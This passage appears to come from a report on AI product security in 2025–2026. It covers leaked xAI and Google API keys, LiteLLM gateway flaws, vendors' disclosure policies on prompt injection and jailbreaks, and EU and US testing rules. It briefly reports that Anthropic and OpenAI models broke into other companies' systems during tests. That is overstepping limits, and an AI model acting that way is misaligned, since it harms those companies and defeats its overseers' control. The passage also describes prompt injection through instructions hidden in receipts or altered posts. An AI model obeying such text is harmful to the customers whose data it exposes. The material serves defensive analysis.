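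Secret scanning found the key and warned its owner. The failure came afterwards, as it did with LiteLLM's master key in 2026. If the alert had also gone to xAI's security team, someone there could have cancelled the key in March. Even if everyone had ignored the alert, a key with a 30-day lifetime would have stopped working by 1 April at the latest. Limiting the key to fewer models would also have reduced the possible harm, since one programmer probably did not need 60.

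xAI had another leak soon afterwards. On 13 July 2025, an employee of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, published a key that opened at least 52 xAI models. The file disappeared from GitHub shortly after Caturegli emailed the employee, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the leak the next day.

### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

xAI's keys were secret from the start. Google's were public for years before they became dangerous.

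Suppose a shop put a map of its branches on its website in 2023. The map runs in the visitor's browser, which has to send Google an API key, so any visitor can read the key. This was acceptable because Google used the key only to identify which project to bill. Google told developers using Maps to paste the key into the page, and stated in a security checklist for Firebase, its service for app developers, that API keys were not secrets.

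Then a programmer at the shop turns on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project to try an idea. The public Maps key may now also give access to Gemini. If so, a stranger who copies the key from the website could read files the shop has uploaded to Gemini and run requests at the shop's expense. Google sent no warning, according to Joe Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by Truffle Security in February 2026.

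No scan at the map's release could have detected this, because the key worked only for Maps at that point, as intended. It began to work for Gemini later, when the cloud project's settings changed. The website's code stayed the same, so the shop had no new release to scan.

The shop could still have prevented the problem when it created the key. Google let customers restrict a key to named services, and a key restricted to Maps would not have gained access to Gemini. But new keys were unrestricted by default, so they worked with every service in the project, including any turned on later. A check before release could have caught the missing restriction. After release, the remedy is to retest public keys whenever someone turns on a new service.

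Leon searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 working keys that gave access to Gemini. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and the researchers used it to retrieve a list of Gemini models.

The search did not cover keys inside mobile apps or on pages missing from the archive, so the total was probably higher. It also did not show how many owners had private files in Gemini or how many keys thieves had used. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) includes developers' reports of bills for $10,000, $82,000 (within 48 hours) and $1 million. These reports came from an email, a Reddit post and a chat group, so they show that some owners were billed for requests they hadn't made, but not how common this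 was.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Truffle Security reports the problem to Google |
| 25 November | Google replies that the behaviour is intended |
| 2 December | After seeing examples from its own websites, Google classifies it as a bug |
| 12 December | Google has begun to block exposed keys from Gemini |
| 26 February 2026 | Truffle Security publishes its findings |
| 7 May | Google starts to block dormant keys |
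| 19 June | Gemini starts to reject unrestricted keys of the old type |
| September | Planned date for Gemini to reject all keys of the old type |

Google's first reply makes some sense, because each part of the system worked as designed and customers could restrict their keys. But PPC Land, a marketing news site, argues that the developers made no mistake, because Google changed what their keys could do and didn't tell them.

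The new type, called an auth key, fixes the underlying cause. According to Google's instructions, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026), each auth key acts for a named service account and works only with Gemini by default. A Maps key therefore no longer works as a Gemini key. Developers can still publish an auth key by mistake, so Google also blocks keys that it detects as leaked, but this protects the owner only if Google finds the key before a thief has used it much.

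### LiteLLM: all the keys in one gateway

Attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM's released packages in March and October 2026. Researchers also found flaws in the genuine gateway that year.

The flaw disclosed in April was in the code that LiteLLM's gateway uses to check API keys. The gateway looks up each caller's key in its database. According to SecurityWeek, this lookup was open to SQL injection because the code put the caller's text directly into the database command. The lookup happened before the gateway decided whether to admit the caller, so anyone who could connect to the gateway could attack it without an account. The corrected code sends the caller's text separately from the command.

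The database held the credentials the gateway uses, and the security company Hive Pro warns that attackers could use them to get into a victim's accounts with AI providers. If an attacker takes over the whole server, the provider keys, the secrets that decrypt stored credentials, and every prompt and response that passes through the gateway are at risk (The Hacker News, 2026).

Sysdig, a security company, observed the first attacks within 36 hours of disclosure (*CVE-2026-42208*, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that the attackers targeted tables containing sensitive information. Hive Pro notes that nobody had publicly confirmed what, if anything, attackers did after getting in, but it advises owners of exposed gateways to assume that someone has broken in. Those owners should replace the stored keys as well as update the software, because keys that someone has already copied will still work after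 an update.

LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its bug bounty and released a fix before publishing the advisory, so companies that updated promptly were never exposed to these attacks. Weekly updates would often have been too slow, because a company that updates once a week has only about a 21% chance of doing so within any given 36 hours.

More flaws followed. The table gives the month in which each one became public.

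| 2026 | Flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| April | SQL injection in the key check | Read the database without an account |
| June | Three flaws used together | Turn an ordinary account into an administrator's and run code on the server |
| September | The gateway accepted made-up tokens for its MCP functions | Open an MCP session without a valid key |
| September | Administrators' custom filters could run any code | Take full control of the server, given an administrator's access |
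| October | Two high-risk flaws | Gain full administrative control and steal API keys |
| December | Missing login check on a function that reads files | Read files without an account |

The two October flaws became public a week before the attack on LiteLLM's release pipeline. *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported them on 14 October. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) and *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) followed the next day. LiteLLM's users again had to update immediately. *Threat Radar* (OffSeq, 2026), a website that lists new vulnerabilities, rates the December flaw critical.

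This list does not prove that LiteLLM is less secure than other gateways. LiteLLM is the most popular open-source gateway, so more people examine it, and AI makes this easier. Wiz's researchers used Claude Code to search for the flaws they published in September.

Some gateways were open because of how their owners had configured them, not because of a software flaw. *Off Guard* (Cohen and Shriki, 2026) reports a Wiz scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet. Roughly 290 of them (9.6%) either required no login or accepted the default master key, which anyone can look up. Their owners could have prevented this by choosing their own master key.

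A gateway lets a company set limits, keep logs and replace keys in one place. Suppose a company has 20 applications that each store their own provider keys, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that at least one application leaks its keys is then 33%, and usually only that application is affected. If the company moves all the keys to a gateway with the same 2% chance of a leak, leaks become much rarer, but each one affects all 20 applications. The average number of applications affected per year is 0.4 either way.

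The gateway therefore reduces the expected harm only if it is harder to break into than a typical application, or if its limits and logs make a leak less damaging. A company can defend one server more carefully than 20. But attackers have more to gain from a gateway, and a single flaw in a popular one lets them attack thousands of companies. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports Wiz's conclusion that companies should protect gateways as they do their most critical systems. Wiz sells cloud security, but the speed of the April attacks supports its advice.

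The company can make a gateway safer by keeping it off the public internet, so that outsiders can't reach flaws like the one in April. It can also set spending caps with the AI providers, because an intruder who controls the gateway can switch off the gateway's own caps. Separate gateways for the most sensitive applications would limit how much one break-in exposes.

### Old mistakes and new consequences

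Most of these failures have causes that programmers knew about long before language models.

| Case | Cause | Older than AI products? | What AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Database without a login | Yes | The logs contained people's conversations with a chatbot |
| Moltbook | No rules on who could read or change data | Yes | Altered posts could give instructions to agents |
| McHire | Default password and no ownership check | Yes | Very little |
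| xAI | Published key that nobody cancelled | Yes | The key opened private models |
| Google | Old keys gained access to a new service | Partly | The new service stored files and charged for each request |
| LiteLLM, April | SQL injection | Yes | One database held keys for many AI providers |

The Google case comes closest to depending on AI, because many companies were adding AI to existing projects and access to a good model is worth stealing. But the same thing could have happened with any sensitive service that accepted the old keys.

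AI may also have contributed to Moltbook's mistake, since its founder says AI wrote all the code. Wiz suggests that AI coding tools turn on row-level security by default. But one case can't show that AI-written code has more such flaws, and DeepSeek left a database open too.

None of these attacks required a model to follow an attacker's instructions, but these cases don't show that prompt injection is rare. Companies like Wiz and GitGuardian search from outside for open databases and published keys, so those are mostly what they find. Such a search would not detect a product that follows instructions hidden in a customer's receipt.

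## Surveys of vendor practice and the rules on testing and access

The researchers who found the McHire flaws struggled to report them because Paradox published no security contact. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found no public way to report flaws to 96 of the 264 AI companies they checked (36%).

### Which flaws vendors say they accept

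The researchers took the companies from nine lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bug bounty sites, the companies' own websites and security.txt files, which list a website's security contact. They collected 168 disclosure policies, which set out how outsiders can report a flaw and often which flaws the company wants to hear about. They may have missed a few contacts, but probably only ones that someone reporting a flaw would also miss.

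About 40% of the companies paid for valid reports and 16% had a formal programme without payment. Others gave only an email address or similar contact. Among companies that provide AI models, 8% had no channel for reports, compared with 68% of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table counts how often these policies accepted or excluded some types of flaw.

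| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond the user's rights | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its replies) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

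The percentages come from very few policies. At most ten of the 264 companies, or about 4%, expressly accepted reports of prompt injection, and only seven explicitly refused all reports about AI. A company may still accept such reports if its policy doesn't cover them. The policy for the code editor Cursor did not mention AI flaws, yet its developers had fixed one that let a prompt injection run code.

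Vendors most often excluded a flaw because it had no demonstrable effect on security or because the model was behaving as expected. Google points out in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This argument is reasonable when a customer talks the support assistant into writing a rude poem, but not when an instruction is hidden in a receipt, because it can harm the customer who uploads the receipt.

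Some vendors also exclude attacks that nobody can reproduce consistently. That is a poor rule for language models, because their answers vary. Vendors should ask for a success rate and the number of attempts instead.

Piao and colleagues found that vendors were most likely to accept flaws described by their effect on security. Someone who uses prompt injection to get another customer's order details from the support assistant should therefore report unauthorised access to data and give the injection as the cause.

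About 67% of the policies that mentioned AI also promised some legal protection to researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of the other policies, and 65% committed to a response time, compared with 31%. Large companies with experienced security teams are more likely both to mention AI and to make these commitments, so the differences don't show that mentioning AI improves a policy.

Vendors were slow to accept reports of AI flaws. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but the first policies to accept such reports, from Google and Microsoft, date from 2023. Policy changes became much more frequent after that, and the study ends in August 2025, so its figures probably understate how many policies now cover AI.

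The sample also leaves out most companies that, like the shop, build a chatbot from someone else's model. A policy shows only what a vendor invites people to report. xAI had a bug bounty programme in 2025, but its leaked key still worked two months after the first warning.

### How many organisations say they test

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consultancy Accenture, surveyed about 800 executives and security specialists in 92 countries. About 64% said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier.

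The question was mainly about tools that organisations adopt, so the survey doesn't show how many vendors attack their own products before release. A "process" could be a month of red teaming or a questionnaire that the supplier fills in. If a quarter of those who said yes relied on questionnaires alone, only 48% of the organisations would have tested anything.

Respondents also have reason to present their organisations well, and Accenture sells security services. Even honest answers show little about how good the testing is. For example, Paradox could truthfully have said that it ran penetration tests, and LiteLLM could truthfully have said that it scanned every release.

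### What the rules require

Rules can require a company to test its product, to control access to it, or to report what goes wrong. A company can meet one of these duties but not another. The table compares the main rules and standards.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Testing | Access control | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring | Test before release | Resist outsiders who try to change the system's use or output | Serious incidents |
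| EU AI Act, most capable general models | In force since August 2025 | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | Protect the model and the computers that hold it | Serious incidents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Test regularly and release without known exploitable flaws | Prevent unauthorised access | Exploited flaws and severe incidents |
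| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Test security before release | Protect APIs, for example with rate limits | Publish a disclosure policy |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary | Test code and models | Restrict access to weights and training data | Set up a way to receive and handle reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risks | Publish how it secures unreleased weights | Critical safety incidents |

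Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must guard against tampering with training data or models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information. The article does not name prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a document fits the description of an input designed to cause a mistake.

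These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Other high-risk systems have until 2028. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it includes Article 15, which is in section 2.

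The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. Since September 2026, manufacturers that learn attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also apply to products already on the market.

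This duty does not cover flaws that only well-meaning researchers have used. The reports will therefore show which flaws attackers exploited but leave out cases like McHire, if Paradox is right that nobody else got in.

ETSI, a European standards body, released EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems, from design to retirement. It is more specific about AI than either law. For example, it requires developers who offer an API to protect the model against attacks made through that API. Following the standard is voluntary and does not by itself prove that a product complies with the AI Act. Only standards that the European Commission has officially listed for that purpose create a legal presumption of compliance.

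In the US, NIST's SP 800-218A (Booth et al., 2024) is also voluntary guidance, though customers can require it by contract. In December 2025, NIST supplemented it with a draft revision of its general framework for secure development and a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. NIST has also been working on security controls for particular uses of AI, including agents.

California's SB 53 is binding, but it covers developers of the most powerful models and focuses on catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and a group led by the Carnegie Endowment's Scott Singer (2026), says the law trusts companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

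### Which rules cover the support assistant

If the shop sells to customers in the EU, Article 15 would not apply to its assistant even after December 2027, because answering questions about household goods is not a high-risk use. It would probably apply if the shop used a similar assistant to filter job applications. The company behind the hosted model may have duties to test that model, but those tests would not cover the shop's order lookup.

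The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover the assistant while it is only a service on the shop's website. If the shop puts the assistant in a mobile app, the app and the server functions it needs may count as a product. The shop would then have to keep technical documents that show compliance with the Act.

| Release check | What the Cyber Resilience Act would ask the shop to document | What it leaves open |
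|---|---|---|
| Design review | An assessment of security risks | Whether the shop thought of hidden instructions in receipts |
| Dependency scanning | A list of software components | Components that other components install |
| Static analysis and dynamic testing | Reports of the tests it ran | Which tools to use and how many flaws they may miss |
| Secret scanning | How it protects data and prevents unauthorised access | Whether it scans the finished files for keys |
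| Red teaming | Tests for the risks in its assessment | How many attempts to allow and whether attacks adapt |

The list of components has to include at least the direct dependencies. A list that stopped there could have missed the malicious LiteLLM version that FutureSearch's Callum McMahon received, because it came through an add-on that depended on LiteLLM. The test reports could come from a scanner that hardly distinguishes vulnerable code from fixed code. A complete set of documents shows that the shop carried out its checks and gives investigators something to examine after a failure, but does not show how many flaws remain.

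The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the law that most clearly covers the assistant already, although it isn't about AI. It requires any company that handles personal data to secure it appropriately, including by regularly testing its safeguards where appropriate. If one customer's order details leak to another, the shop generally has 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A test that signs in as one customer and requests another's order would provide the relevant evidence.

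### Government tests of hacking ability

The US government has also begun to test leading models before release, but its purpose is to measure how well they can carry out cyberattacks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, tells agencies to create a classified process for this testing. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

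Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

A government request can affect a model's release even when compliance is voluntary. In late June, before the testing framework was ready, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

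The administration completed the framework by early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. A White House official gave no immediate details of how the government would score the tests or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

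Secrecy helps because developers could train a model to do badly on published tasks, and the tasks might give attackers ideas. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing how many attempts a model gets, whether its safeguards are on, or how close it came to the threshold, so they can't judge what a favourable result means.

The tests also affected Britain's AI Security Institute, which usually examines new models before release. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the aim was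 to make sure that US systems were secure first.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had later reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that the administration's AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Executive Order 14409 does not require this. Neither company had confirmed the request or its reversal when these reports appeared.

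All these US tests measure what a model could do to other people's software, not whether the product has flaws that let outsiders attack it. CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, looked for flaws in the product itself. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't show whether the product is secure. The shop's small sorting model would score close to zero even if its file contained malicious code, and a model that is excellent at hacking could sit behind an API that checks every request correctly. If the government found that the hosted model is poor at hacking, the shop still wouldn't know whether the model obeys instructions in a receipt.

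### Should outside testing be mandatory?

The main argument for outside testing is that companies have an interest in a good result and may not notice what their own tests miss. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues support this, because adaptive attacks beat defences that had done well in their developers' tests.

*Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, argues that companies hold most of the information about their models, so governments that can't verify companies' claims will have to make rules without knowing much about the risks or the safeguards. The paper expects that many governments, before allowing a model's use, will want assurance that its developers have tested it properly.

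Government tests raise the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes assessments by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from AI developers. This would make testing more independent, but developers would still take part voluntarily.

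CAISI, now called CAISSI, may also be at risk of losing its independence from the White House. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Opponents of mandatory testing argue first that it is burdensome. Executive Order 14409 attributes US leadership in AI partly to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Even the Federation of American Scientists accepts that adding an assessor takes time and resources, though it considers this manageable because the research centres already have staff and secure facilities.

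That answer works for a few leading models but not for thousands of ordinary products. Suppose an outside test of the support assistant costs $20,000 and the shop releases a new version every month. Testing every version would cost $240,000 a year. If the shop tested only one version a year, the result would be out of date after the next release.

Another objection is the delay. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a model and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. Waiting can harm security as well as sales, because the trusted partners who receive the model next are supposed to use it to protect critical infrastructure. If open-weight models catch up in about eight months regardless, a 90-day wait takes up more than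 a third of the defenders' head start, and a 30-day wait takes up about an eighth.

Outside testing can also lead to leaks. A testing body would hold unreleased models and descriptions of unfixed flaws, which would make it an attractive target. To address this, the order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider threats. The White House showed a similar worry about who gets a powerful model early when it justified delaying British access by saying that US systems should be secure first. A tester can reduce the danger by deleting its copies, reporting flaws privately and publishing details only after a fix.

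The hardest objection to answer is that tests may become a formality. *Trust but Verify* warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies. The security audits that Paradox passed show how tests can become a formality. If a law requires only a certificate, companies have reason to choose the cheapest tester and the easiest test.

A voluntary agreement among six leading companies leaves room for the same problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a White House accord on safety practices on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. But the companies will choose their own auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors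 to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A stricter rule could avoid some of these problems by specifying the test as well as the certificate. It could require testers to attack the complete product, adapt their attacks, and report the number of attempts and the version they tested. It would still need to exempt small changes from retesting, or companies might postpone urgent fixes.

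The EU's Cyber Resilience Act lets most manufacturers assess their own products but generally requires an outside assessment for certain sensitive products, such as firewalls. An app containing the support assistant would probably qualify for self-assessment, so the shop would test it, write the report and declare that it complies.
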